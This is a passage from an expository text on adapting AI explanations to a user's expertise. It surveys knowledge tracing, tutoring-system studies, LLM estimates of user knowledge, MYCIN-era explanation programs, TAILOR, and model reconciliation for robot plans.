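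The simplest method is to ask users to rate their own expertise, as some systems do. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, found that these self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. They collected 515 conversations in which people used a shopping assistant to find the product that best fitted a short story, such as a camera for photographing distant birds. Participants had first rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts, then judged 30 factual statements about that type of product.

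People's ratings of their own knowledge matched their test scores only weakly. Self-described novices found the right product 44.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for self-described experts. Test scores showed the opposite pattern, with the top fifth finding it 40.4% of the time and the bottom fifth 35.9%. These gaps are small, but the weak match is reason enough to distrust self-ratings.

A user's wording gives some clues to what they know. High scorers looking for a camera typically used words like "lens" and "autofocus", while low scorers tended to use words like "bird" and "look". High scorers also mentioned more specific features per conversation (9.0, compared with 6.8 for low scorers). Much of that difference came from high scorers writing more, since specific features made up 63% of the needs they described and 60% for low scorers. A beginner who writes a lot could therefore be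 mistaken for an expert. Low scorers also asked more clarifying questions, but people can ask only about gaps they have noticed.

Gaze and hesitation are harder to interpret, because someone who stares at a chart may be interested, confused or distracted. Karerwa (2026), in *Effects of Personalization in Large Language Model Tutors on Cognitive Load*, measured the pupils of 40 people learning mathematics, since pupils widen with mental effort. Personalised tutoring reduced pupil dilation but made no significant difference to quiz accuracy, so a drop in measured effort does not show that a user learned more.

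### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring systems have long needed such estimates. As The Hechinger Report recounts, developers built systems that estimated what a student knew and chose the next problem accordingly, well before ChatGPT. A standard method, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s, is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats each piece of knowledge as something a student either has or lacks, and keeps a running probability, p, that the student has it. Answers are imperfect evidence, so the method also uses two error rates:

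- the **slip rate**, s, is the probability that someone who has the knowledge answers wrongly
- the **guess rate**, g, is the probability that someone who lacks it answers correctly.

Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

- after a right answer: p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]
- after a wrong answer: ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

Suppose the bank wants to find out whether Nora knows that her scores compare her with the average applicant. It initially estimates a 0.4 probability that she does, then asks her a question with four options. Let the slip rate be 0.1 and the guess rate 0.25. All the rates in this example are illustrative, and a real system would have to estimate them from data.

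Of 100 users like Nora, 40 would know the fact, and 36 of those would answer correctly. Of the 60 who wouldn't know it, 15 would guess correctly. Users who know the fact would give 36 of the 51 right answers, so a right answer raises the estimate for Nora to 36/51, or about 0.71. Of the 49 users who answer wrongly, only four would know the fact, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 0.08.

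Suppose the system shows Nora an explanation and she replies, "I see." Nearly everyone who understands would say that, but so would most people who don't, out of politeness or because they think they have understood. With a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.8, her reply barely changes the estimate.

| Nora's response | Slip rate | Guess rate | Estimate (from 0.40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
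| Right answer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| "I see" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| "I don't follow" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Seven or eight replies of "I see" would raise the estimate of a user's knowledge as much as one right answer. Even that assumes each reply is independent evidence, but a user who says "I see" out of politeness will do so every time. "I don't follow" is much more informative because few people say it when they have understood.

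The full method also allows for learning. After each step it replaces p with p + (1 − p)t, where t is the probability that someone who lacked the knowledge has just acquired it. If t is 0.2, Nora's estimate after a wrong answer rises from 0.08 to 0.27 to allow for the chance that she learned from the correction. This adjustment is risky when applied to explanations. If the system counted every explanation Nora opened as a chance to learn and never tested her, three explanations would raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.69 even if she read none of them.

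The basic method also cannot represent a false belief. Nora believes that a minus sign means an input is too low, which leads her to the right conclusion about on-time payments and the time since her last application, but the wrong one about credit used. Someone who shared this belief would almost always "guess" correctly about the first two and almost never about the third. Nora's answer to a question about payments would raise the system's estimate that she understands, while a question about credit used would expose her mistake.

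*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing the probabilities with a short summary written by a language model. Such a summary can describe a misconception. Given a good summary of what a student knew, strong language models predicted the student's answers almost perfectly. Writing that summary from the student's earlier answers was harder.

### When the estimate is missing or wrong

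Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a system without information about its user has to either guess which explanation the user needs or include everything that any user might need.

A complete explanation can be too advanced for the user. In the 200-person experiment by Xuan and colleagues, most participants had little or no training in machine learning, and they found the whole model much harder to read correctly than the decision surface, which showed less.

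Explaining what a user already knows can also do harm. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, a term introduced by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues in 2003. Guidance that helps beginners can fail to help people who know more, or even make them learn less. In one study of trainee electricians, beginners learned best from circuit diagrams with explanatory text built in, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone. The usual explanation is that people use up some of their limited working memory reading text they don't need and matching it with what they already know. These studies measured learning rather than decisions about AI advice, but they give some reason to doubt that the bank can explain the basics to everyone without doing harm.

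A system can also **miss a misunderstanding**, especially if it waits for the user to show doubt, because people who read too much into an explanation can be more confident than those who see its limits. Users who are confused may not report it either. The thesis *Personalizing explanations of AI hints based on user characteristics* includes a study of whether people turned to explanations when a tutoring system's hints confused them, but no participant reported confusion. The hints may have been clear, or participants may not have noticed or admitted their confusion.

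The remaining mistake is to assume that the user shares the explainer's knowledge. MYCIN's builders left out the reason for pairing two antibiotics because every specialist knew it. People make the same mistake in much simpler tasks. In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for listeners to name. The tappers predicted that listeners would name about half, but listeners named only three of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine the taps without it.

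Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, warn that AI systems could overestimate people's abilities or lack common ground with them. They think better metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own reasoning, would help. It includes checking whether the system has the information it needs, such as what the other person can do. They also argue that explainability depends on metacognition, because to justify a decision, a system must either observe how it reached the decision or work backwards to a plausible account, and both require it to reason about its own reasoning.

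This argument is theoretical, and a system could be good at monitoring its own reasoning yet poor at judging other people's. But it suggests that the bank's system should ask Nora another question before choosing an explanation, because an estimate of 0.44 is close to a coin toss.

### A tutor that explains its hints

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has run two experiments on personalised explanations in a tutoring system. The system teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as sudoku, in which the solver chooses values that obey a set of rules. It gives hints to students who seem to be learning poorly, and they can view up to six pages explaining why a hint appeared and how the system chose it.

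To decide who needs a hint, the system looks at how students use the software. The researchers used records of 110 earlier students to group them by behaviour and by how much they had learned, and an algorithm found rules that distinguished the groups. For example, students tended to learn less if they often had the software solve the problem automatically and rarely clicked on individual links in the problem's diagram. Those who paused to think after clicking on a link tended to learn more. Each time a new student does something, the system checks which rules the student's behaviour fits, gives more weight to those that separate the groups better, and predicts whether the student belongs with those who learned more or those who learned less. In an earlier evaluation, it put 84% of students in the right group. The predictions are based on study habits, so they don't show which facts a student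 has misunderstood.

The first experiment in *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) compared 24 students who had opened explanations of the hints they received with 17 who received hints without explanations. The students with explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful, but did not learn significantly more. On average, they gained 49% of the marks they had missed in a first test, and the others gained 45%.

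The average seemed to combine opposite effects. Less conscientious students learned more with explanations than without, and more conscientious students learned less. The researchers suggest that conscientious students follow a hint anyway, while others need a reason to. However, they tested 11 traits and abilities, and only conscientiousness significantly changed the effect of explanations on learning (p = 0.035). If none of the 11 mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would look significant. Students who disliked demanding mental work spent less time reading the explanations.

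Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) used questionnaires to recruit students low in both conscientiousness and enjoyment of mental work for the second experiment in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If they closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The other 16 had to click to see an explanation.

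| | Explanation on request | Explanation opened automatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who read beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average share of missing marks gained | 20% | 70% |

The averages exclude a few outliers, and the reading times also exclude people with missing eye-tracking data. Students who saw explanations automatically also rated their understanding of the hints higher, but the researchers tested only their knowledge of the algorithm.

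This is a large gain, but it is weak evidence for personalisation. Because all the students had the same profile, the experiment could not show whether other students would have benefited just as much from automatic explanations. The explanations also had the same content for both groups, so the study did not test whether a system should tailor that content. Finally, the comparison group gained unusually little, less than half as much as either group in the first experiment, possibly because of the kind of students the researchers selected or chance in a small group.

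The message that encouraged students to keep reading shows how a crude user model can go wrong. Ten students saw it and seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had spent more than 27 seconds with the explanations on an earlier visit. Parts of the text stayed the same from one hint to the next, so following the message would have meant rereading what they already knew. Bahel and colleagues propose taking earlier reading into account, which needs only a record of the pages each student has seen.

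### What language models pick up about education

Developers have to build a user model into a tutoring system, but a language model may form one without being designed to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one inside Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, income or education. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each characteristic from Llama's internal activations as it processed a conversation. The best probe for education chose correctly among three levels 96% of the time.

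Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier given only the text of the conversations, and no data from inside Llama, predicted the four characteristics with 92% to 98% accuracy. The role-played users' words revealed their characteristics, so the probes could neither establish nor rule out that Llama represents a user's education.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed Llama's activations towards "college" or "some schooling" and asked it 30 questions. For every question, GPT-4 correctly matched the two answers to the two education levels. When the researchers changed the income estimate in the same way, Llama told a supposedly poorer user that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the change. The experiment shows that changing an internal estimate can change the answer, sometimes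 for the worse, but it does not show how well Llama estimates a real person's education.

The researchers then let 19 people chat with Llama while a dashboard showed its guesses about them. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had a college degree, so a system that always guessed "college" would have scored 100% on education. Over the whole conversation, guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. Another participant noticed that answers became much shorter when they changed the education or income setting. Seven people worried about their privacy, although some were glad that the dashboard let them see and correct the guesses.

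Real conversations contain fewer clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Kimi K2.6 about 7,500 conversations between real people and chatbots, and asked it to guess facts about each user. It chose the correct education level, out of three, for 33% of users. This was no better than random guessing, and always choosing the most common level would have scored 60%. The researchers had switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, which may reveal little about schooling. Kimi did better at judging users' English, but too often assumed they were native speakers. An explanation based on that guess could be too difficult for the people who most needed simpler wording.

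Education is also a poor guide to how much a user knows about the subject. A school leaver who has worked in a bank may know far more about credit scoring than a professor of physics.

### Estimating knowledge from messages and typing

In three recent studies, language models estimated people's knowledge of particular subjects. Kostric and colleagues gave two models the shopping conversations and asked them to place each user at one of three knowledge levels based on the test scores. Depending on the model and the instructions, 21% to 49% of the estimates were right. The best model the researchers trained for the task reached 52%.

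In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) used typing behaviour as well as text to estimate expertise. They recorded 1,270 questions that 40 students typed to a chatbot about chemistry, computer science and business. For each word, they measured how long the student held down the keys, the gaps between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of deletions. More expert students typed technical terms faster and more evenly. GPT-4.1 estimated each student's expertise on each question, from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). It was off by 0.49 points on average when it used only the text, 0.79 when it used only the typing, and 0.40 when it used both.

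*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested seven language models on the messages from a company's Slack workspace. The models listed skills and technical terms from each person's messages and estimated how well the person knew them. Of these people, 27 also rated their own knowledge of the same items from 0 to 100, and the models' estimates differed from these ratings by 21 to 33 points on average.

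These results look less impressive beside a system that ignores the evidence and gives everyone the same estimate.

| Study | Result with language models | Giving everyone the same estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kostric and colleagues | 21–52% right | About 60% right ("intermediate") |
| Park and colleagues | Off by 0.40 points out of 5 | Off by about 0.95 ("novice") |
| Watanabe and Ishimaru | Off by 21–33 points out of 100 | Off by about 25 (always 50) |

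The figures in the right-hand column are rough calculations. The first is based on the assumption that the test conversations had the same mix of users as the whole study, where about three fifths of people were at the middle level. The last is based on the assumption that self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

Only Park and colleagues clearly beat this simple alternative, but their method was given ten other questions from the same student, each with the student's own rating of their expertise. A new user would have to supply those ratings first. Park and colleagues also report an error 66% lower than the best competing method's, but that competing method was off by 1.16 points, which is worse than calling everyone a novice.

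Park and colleagues, like Watanabe and Ishimaru, judged their estimates against self-ratings. If self-ratings are as unreliable as the shopping study suggests, a system could match them closely and still be wrong about what people know, because it would learn to treat overconfident users as experts.

Collecting this evidence also intrudes on users' privacy. A full record of keystrokes includes words that the user deleted before sending. Watanabe and Ishimaru sent parts of the company's messages to outside AI providers, which they acknowledge many organisations would not allow. The benefit of extra data may not justify the intrusion. Estimates were poor for people who had written very few messages, but beyond that, even ten times as many messages did not reliably improve accuracy. Many workplace messages are small talk or arrangements for meetings, and people rarely write down everything they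 know.

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes a system in which a language model asks the user a question before answering, records what the reply reveals, estimates the user's expertise and writes an answer to suit it. The design includes users simulated by a language model, with lists of concepts they know and don't know and ways of declining to answer. Real users may decline too, because a question takes time and can feel like an exam. But if the bank asks Nora what a minus sign in her table means, she can see what it is trying to find out about her and choose whether to answer. She could not do that if the bank estimated her knowledge from her typing or her old messages.

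## Choosing which reasoning steps to show by level of expertise

The prototype that Wallis and Shortliffe built in response to MYCIN's unexplained drug rule uses an estimate of what the user knows to choose which steps in a chain of causes to show in its explanation.

The prototype stores medical knowledge as concepts joined by rules. Its builders gave each concept a complexity score, for how hard it is, and an importance score, for how much it matters to the reasoning. Users enter their own expertise, E, on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is an expert. The program also keeps a detail level, D, which starts at E + 2. When a user asks how one condition causes another, the program shows a concept in the chain if it meets at least one of these conditions:

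- it is at either end of the chain
- its complexity is between E and D, inclusive
- its importance is at least E + 2

The lower limit on complexity leaves out steps the user probably finds obvious, and the upper limit leaves out steps that are probably too hard. When a hidden step falls between two visible ones, the program connects them directly. If A causes B and B causes C, for example, hiding B produces the statement that A causes C. When a user asks for more detail, D rises by two and E stays the same.

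### From overactive glands to kidney stones

Wallis and Shortliffe's main example is how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. In this condition, the glands in the neck that regulate calcium release too much hormone. The hormone raises the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that stimulates osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. The bone releases calcium into the blood (hypercalcaemia), more calcium passes into the urine, and stones form.

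| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 (range 3–5) | Expertise 3, more detail (3–7) | Expertise 6 (6–8) | Expertise 7 (7–9), narrower question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | End point | End point | End point | End point |
| Elevated cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | – | – | – | Shown |
| Increased osteoclast activity | 8 | 1 | – | – | Shown | Shown |
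| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | Shown | Shown | End point |
| Hypercalcaemia | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown for importance | Not asked |
| Increased urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | – | Shown | Shown | Not asked |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | Not asked |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | End point | End point | End point | Not asked |

At expertise 3, the answer shows only that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcaemia, which causes kidney stones. It leaves out four concepts because they are too complex and "calcium-based kidney stones" because it is too simple. Asking for more detail raises the upper limit on complexity to 7, which adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. Osteoclast activity stays hidden because its complexity is 8.

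The user then changes the expertise level to 7 and asks a narrower question, how hyperparathyroidism leads to bone breakdown. The program now shows cyclic AMP and osteoclast activity. It also shows bone breakdown, whose complexity of 6 is below the range, because the chain ends there. At expertise 3, both intermediate concepts would be too complex, so the program would bridge them and give the useless answer that hyperparathyroidism causes bone breakdown, which the user had already said.

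In the exchange at expertise 6, hypercalcaemia qualifies only because of its importance score. Its complexity of 3 is far below the range, but its importance of 8 is exactly two points above the user's expertise. At expertise 7 it would no longer qualify, and an answer to the full question would go straight from osteoclast activity to urinary calcium.

Wallis and Shortliffe do not illustrate the bottom of the scale, where the rule behaves oddly. These are the numbers of steps it gives between the end points of the full chain:

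| Expertise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps shown | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A complete beginner (level 1) gets four steps, including urinary calcium, which the program hides from someone at level 3 as too complex. The program compares importance with expertise, so at level 1 an importance of only 3 is enough for a step to be shown. A fixed threshold, such as 8, would prevent this, but experts would then have to read about hypercalcaemia every time.

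### Difficult links and weak ones

A complicated rule can link two simple concepts, so the prototype gives rules a complexity score too, and builders can attach a short note to a rule. The program adds the note when it shows both concepts but the rule is too complex for the user. In one example, a laboratory finds bilirubin, a product of broken-down red blood cells, in the fluid around a fetus. The program concludes that the fetus may be losing red blood cells, and the note explains how bilirubin gets from the fetus's blood into the fluid. A similar note about synergism would have helped the student who could not see why MYCIN paired two antibiotics.

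The bilirubin answer also lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury, so the user can see why the conclusion is uncertain. The answers about kidney stones don't indicate any uncertainty. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981), each rule has a certainty factor between −1 and +1. The rule from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones has a factor of only 0.5. If certainties multiply along the chain, as they do in MYCIN, all seven rules together give about 0.2. But at every expertise level the program states only that one thing causes the next, and a user at expertise 3 cannot see the step where the link is weak.

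The filter also cannot show what the builders left out, at any expertise setting. The hormone makes the kidneys retain calcium, which counteracts the rise in urinary calcium, but Wallis and Shortliffe omitted this effect to keep the example simple.

### Parts for experts, processes for novices

In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), Cécile Paris questioned whether only the level of detail should change with the user's expertise. To find out what human writers do, Paris compared descriptions of the same devices in adult encyclopedias, junior encyclopedias and school textbooks, as well as two car manuals, one for mechanics and one for beginners.

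The texts for knowledgeable readers mostly described an object's parts and their properties. An adult encyclopedia's entry on the telephone lists the transmitter, receiver and housing, then describes each main part, with details such as the transmitter's diaphragm being clamped at its edges. The texts for novices mostly described a process. The junior encyclopedia's entry follows the sound of a voice as it vibrates the diaphragm and squeezes grains of carbon together, which lets more current through. It mentions only the parts that come up in this process, so it omits the housing.

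Paris concluded that expertise affects the kind of information people need as well as the amount. Experts can work out how the parts of a device act together, so explaining the process would tell them what they already know. Novices cannot, so a list of parts would not tell them how the device works.

Paris built this difference into a program called TAILOR. Paris's thesis, *The Use of Explicit User Models in Text Generation* (1987), gives two of its descriptions of a microphone:

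| Fact about the microphone | For a novice | For an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It changes sound waves into current | Yes | Yes |
| It has a disc-shaped metal diaphragm | Yes | Yes |
| Sound waves make the diaphragm vibrate | Yes | No |
| Compressing the granules lowers their resistance, so the current rises | Yes | No |
| The diaphragm is clamped at its edges | No | Yes |
| A system of a cavity and a button broadens the response | No | Yes |

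Neither description is a shortened version of the other. Wallis and Shortliffe's program can also show experts and novices different concepts, because its range has both a lower and an upper limit. But those concepts are all causes in a single chain, so changing the range would never produce a description of parts.

One weakness of the encyclopedia evidence is that junior encyclopedias are for children, who differ from adults in reading ability as well as in what they know about telephones. The car manuals are a better comparison, since both kinds are presumably for adults, but Paris examined only a few examples from them. The texts also show only what writers chose to do, and Paris acknowledges in the thesis that no psychological experiment had tested whether readers' expertise explains the choice.

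### Users who know some of the parts

TAILOR's user model lists the objects a user knows and the basic concepts they understand, such as electricity, rather than placing them on a scale from novice to expert. If the user knows the object being described, the more general type it belongs to, or at least half of its functionally important parts, TAILOR starts by describing the parts. Otherwise it starts by explaining how the object works. It then makes a similar choice for each important part.

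For this purpose, a telephone has two important parts: the transmitter, which is a kind of microphone, and the receiver, which is a kind of loudspeaker.

| What the user knows | How TAILOR describes a telephone |
| --- | --- |
| Neither part | Speaking into the transmitter produces a varying current, which flows through the receiver and reproduces the sound |
| Loudspeakers | Lists the parts and describes the receiver as a loudspeaker with a small diaphragm, but explains step by step how the transmitter turns sound into current |
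| Loudspeakers and microphones | Lists the parts and their properties, with no account of the process |

If TAILOR had only a single score for the user's expertise, it could not explain the transmitter but leave out the explanation of the receiver. For a pulse telephone, which has three important parts, the program can write eight different descriptions that start with the parts.

TAILOR can also break a step in the process into smaller ones. It includes these smaller steps if the user understands the concepts involved. Otherwise, it leaves them out and asks whether the user wants to see them, which could frustrate a beginner who needs them to learn the concept.

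Paris chose the "at least half" threshold as a rule of thumb. It treats all the important parts as equally informative, but knowing what a loudspeaker does may not help much in understanding how a telephone works.

### Scores, lists and one mathematician's judgement

Wallis and Shortliffe's method depends on scores that people set by hand, and a large medical program would need thousands of them. A fixed importance score also may not suit every question. Wallis and Shortliffe note that biochemical detail matters little for understanding hormone disorders but a great deal for glycogen storage diseases, in which the body cannot process stored sugar normally. They left the problem of calculating the scores automatically to future research.

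In *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation*, Schiller and Benzmüller (2009) learned from examples instead of setting scores by hand. They worked on mathematical proofs because theorem-proving programs usually spell out every inference, while mathematicians skip the easy ones. A mathematician with tutoring experience judged whether each of 135 proof steps was too small, too big or appropriate. The software recorded features of each step, such as how many inferences it combined and how many of its concepts the reader had yet to master. A learning program then found rules that reproduced the judgements.

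The best set of rules agreed with the mathematician on 86.7% of steps that the program had not learned from, compared with roughly 70% if every step were labelled "appropriate". The program had therefore learned some of this one mathematician's preferences, but Schiller and Benzmüller left open whether other experts would share them. They also did not test whether readers could follow the resulting proofs.

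*Evonne* (2022) presents a tool that uses a list of terms known to the user rather than scores. The tool displays proofs about formal definitions and hides the proof of any statement that contains only known terms. Someone who knows the terms "gland" and "sebaceous gland" would not see the steps proving that one is a type of the other. If there are several proofs, the tool can choose one that relies more on what the user knows. But people can know two terms without knowing how they are connected. A patient may have heard of both hyperparathyroidism and kidney stones, and this method would hide the explanation the patient needs.

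Lists can at least represent uneven knowledge, which a single number cannot. A kidney specialist and a bone specialist might both enter 7 in Wallis and Shortliffe's program, even though the kidney specialist may need help with osteoclasts and the bone specialist with urinary calcium. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested keeping separate estimates for different areas and correcting them as the user asks questions, but their experiments did not concentrate on this. According to Paris's thesis, a later program, Sleeman's UMFE, kept the complexity and importance scores but asked users a few questions to work out which concepts they knew. Wallis and Shortliffe's program also relies on self-ratings, which are a poor guide to knowledge.

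Wallis and Shortliffe also report no user tests. Their sample exchanges show that the program follows its rules, but not that a user at expertise 3 understands more from the short answer than from the full chain.

### Learned models

All these programs start from explicit facts or reasoning steps. The neural network the bank used to refuse Nora a higher card limit has only layers of arithmetic, so there are no reasoning steps to filter. The bank could write its own chain of reasoning, in which heavy credit use leaves a borrower with little spare money and so makes missed payments more likely, and then shorten it for loan officers. But this would explain why lenders generally worry about heavy credit use, not how the network reached 38.

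*I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) also matches explanations to a user's expertise, but it explains neural networks that classify images, and it selects example images instead of reasoning steps. The method finds a set of visual concepts in the network's internal activity. The user then labels some images, and the method estimates how much the user relies on each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. It builds a simulated user from these estimates and uses it to choose the training images and highlighted regions that should teach the real user most about the network.

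To choose them, the method calculates

g(y | x) − g(y | x, e),

where g is the simulated user's confidence in the network's label y, x is the image and e is the explanation. It selects the images with the largest difference, where seeing the network's reasons would make the simulated user doubt its label most. Rong and colleagues based this on research showing that people learn more from correcting errors they made confidently.

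In a test with 100 people, half saw 20 examples selected by the method, and half saw 20 selected by an earlier method that treats all users alike. Participants then predicted the network's labels for 15 new images. On road signs, the group with the new method was 11.5% more accurate. On birds, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

This is better evidence than Wallis and Shortliffe or Paris had, because it comes from a comprehension test. But Rong and colleagues chose all the examples in advance for one simulated user, who could tell apart only two of four similar classes, rather than tailoring them to each participant. They gave participants a preliminary task to make them think like that user. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the gain on road signs may not have come from modelling expertise. Rong and colleagues compared matched and mismatched examples only with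 simulated users, one of whom sorted objects by colour and the other by shape. Examples chosen for the wrong user helped much less.

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering produce something closer to Wallis and Shortliffe's chain. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that developers optimise this reasoning for the model's performance, not users' comprehension. It proposes prompting the model to divide its reasoning into self-contained steps. Users can then correct a faulty step, and the model keeps the correct steps before it and writes a new answer. *ReTrace* (2025) presents a tool that groups a model's reasoning into summaries and lets users open the details, much like asking Wallis and Shortliffe's program for more detail. In both designs, users decide which steps to examine, so neither needs an expertise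 score.

Other work, like Paris's, changes the kind of information given. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes explanations at three levels, from broad overviews to accounts of individual weights and activations for developers. Adding detail to an overview would not produce an account of weights. Park and colleagues' system estimates expertise from wording and typing. In their examples, novices get a conceptual introduction and experts get formal theory.

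Hiding steps is riskier when a language model wrote them. In Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, people had entered every rule, and the program used the same rules to reason and to explain. A language model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, and any of them may be wrong. If a filter hid a wrong step from an expert because it seemed obvious, the expert would lose the chance to catch the error.

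## Explaining only where the user's model differs from the system's

Wallis and Shortliffe's program chose which steps to show by how difficult they were. It kept no record of what a user wrongly believed, so it could not single out the one fact that would clear up a misunderstanding. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called **model reconciliation**, which compares the system's assumptions with the user's and explains only the differences that make the system's decision look wrong.

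Chakraborti and colleagues developed this approach for robots and other systems that make plans, which are sequences of actions that reach a goal. Earlier planning programs mostly justified a plan using only their own model, which the researchers call a soliloquy.

### When the best plan looks wrong

A planning model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it can happen), effects and a cost. Model reconciliation uses two such models, R and H. The robot plans with R, and H represents what the user believes about the robot.

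The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinite if it does not. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot picks a plan that is optimal in its own model:

C(π, R) = C*(R)

The same plan puzzles the user if

C(π, H) > C*(H)

because she either sees a cheaper plan or expects this one to fail. An explanation is a set of corrections that brings H closer to R. It is **complete** if the plan is optimal in the corrected model H′, so that C(π, H′) = C*(H′). A complete explanation rules out every better alternative the user might have in mind, so the system need not ask which one she was thinking of.

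Suppose an advice program tells Nora to cut her credit use to 55%, wait until seven months after her last application, and then apply again. She thinks cutting her credit use would be enough, so the wait seems pointless to her. The program can correct this by telling her that 55% alone would bring her score only to 46, which is not enough, and it does not need to show her the whole table of contributions.

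### The Fetch robot's arm

Chakraborti and colleagues' main example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who does not know about tucking expects it to pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot's plan has four actions, and the user's has three.

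The two models differ in three ways:

- A: moving requires a tucked arm
- B: moving requires a lowered torso
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso

The user knows that a separate action, crouching, lowers the torso, but thinks that tucking affects only the arm. Working through every combination of corrections gives these results:

| Corrections given | Cheapest plan in the user's model | Robot's plan in the user's model | Complete? |
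| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4 | No |
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Fails | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
| A and B | 5 | Fails | No |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |

An explanation is **concise** if it contains few corrections. The shortest complete explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues call the minimally complete explanation, contains only correction A. The full list of differences is also complete but three times as long.

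Learning B later would undo the short explanation. The user would think the robot's plan is impossible, because in her model tucking the arm leaves the torso up. She would expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, at a total cost of 5. An explanation is **monotonic** if no further true correction can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here has two corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C, but according to the table, A and C would work equally well.

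Those two pairs are not equally safe. A user who knows only B and C will think crouching with the arm stretched out is as good as tucking it, since both plans cost 4. The explanation counts as complete because she sees no *better* plan, but she could still order the robot to drive off with its arm out. A user who knows A and C would always have it tuck first. A complete explanation covers only one plan, so it does not guarantee that the user could operate the robot safely.

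### Searching through the corrections

To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and applies corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. For each set of corrections, it finds the best plan under the corrected model and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. Because it tries smaller sets first, the first set that passes this check is the shortest explanation.

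To find a monotonic explanation, the program works backwards from the robot's model. It searches for the largest set of corrections it can safely withhold, and the remaining corrections become the explanation. If withholding one set makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that includes it.

With n differences between the user's model and the system's, there are 2ⁿ possible models (1,024 for ten differences), and checking each one means solving a planning problem. On four block-stacking problems, finding the shortest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

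The explanations were much shorter than the full list in two of three standard planning tasks, each with four problems:

| Task | All differences | Smallest monotonic explanation | Shortest complete explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Controlling a rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Delivering goods | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The researchers created each user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. Real misconceptions are unlikely to be random, so these figures are weak evidence of how much shorter explanations for real people would be.

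### Explaining a route to a commander

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the study's scenario, a robot searches a building after a disaster while a human commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble blocks some paths, so the robot's best route can look strange or impossible on the old map.

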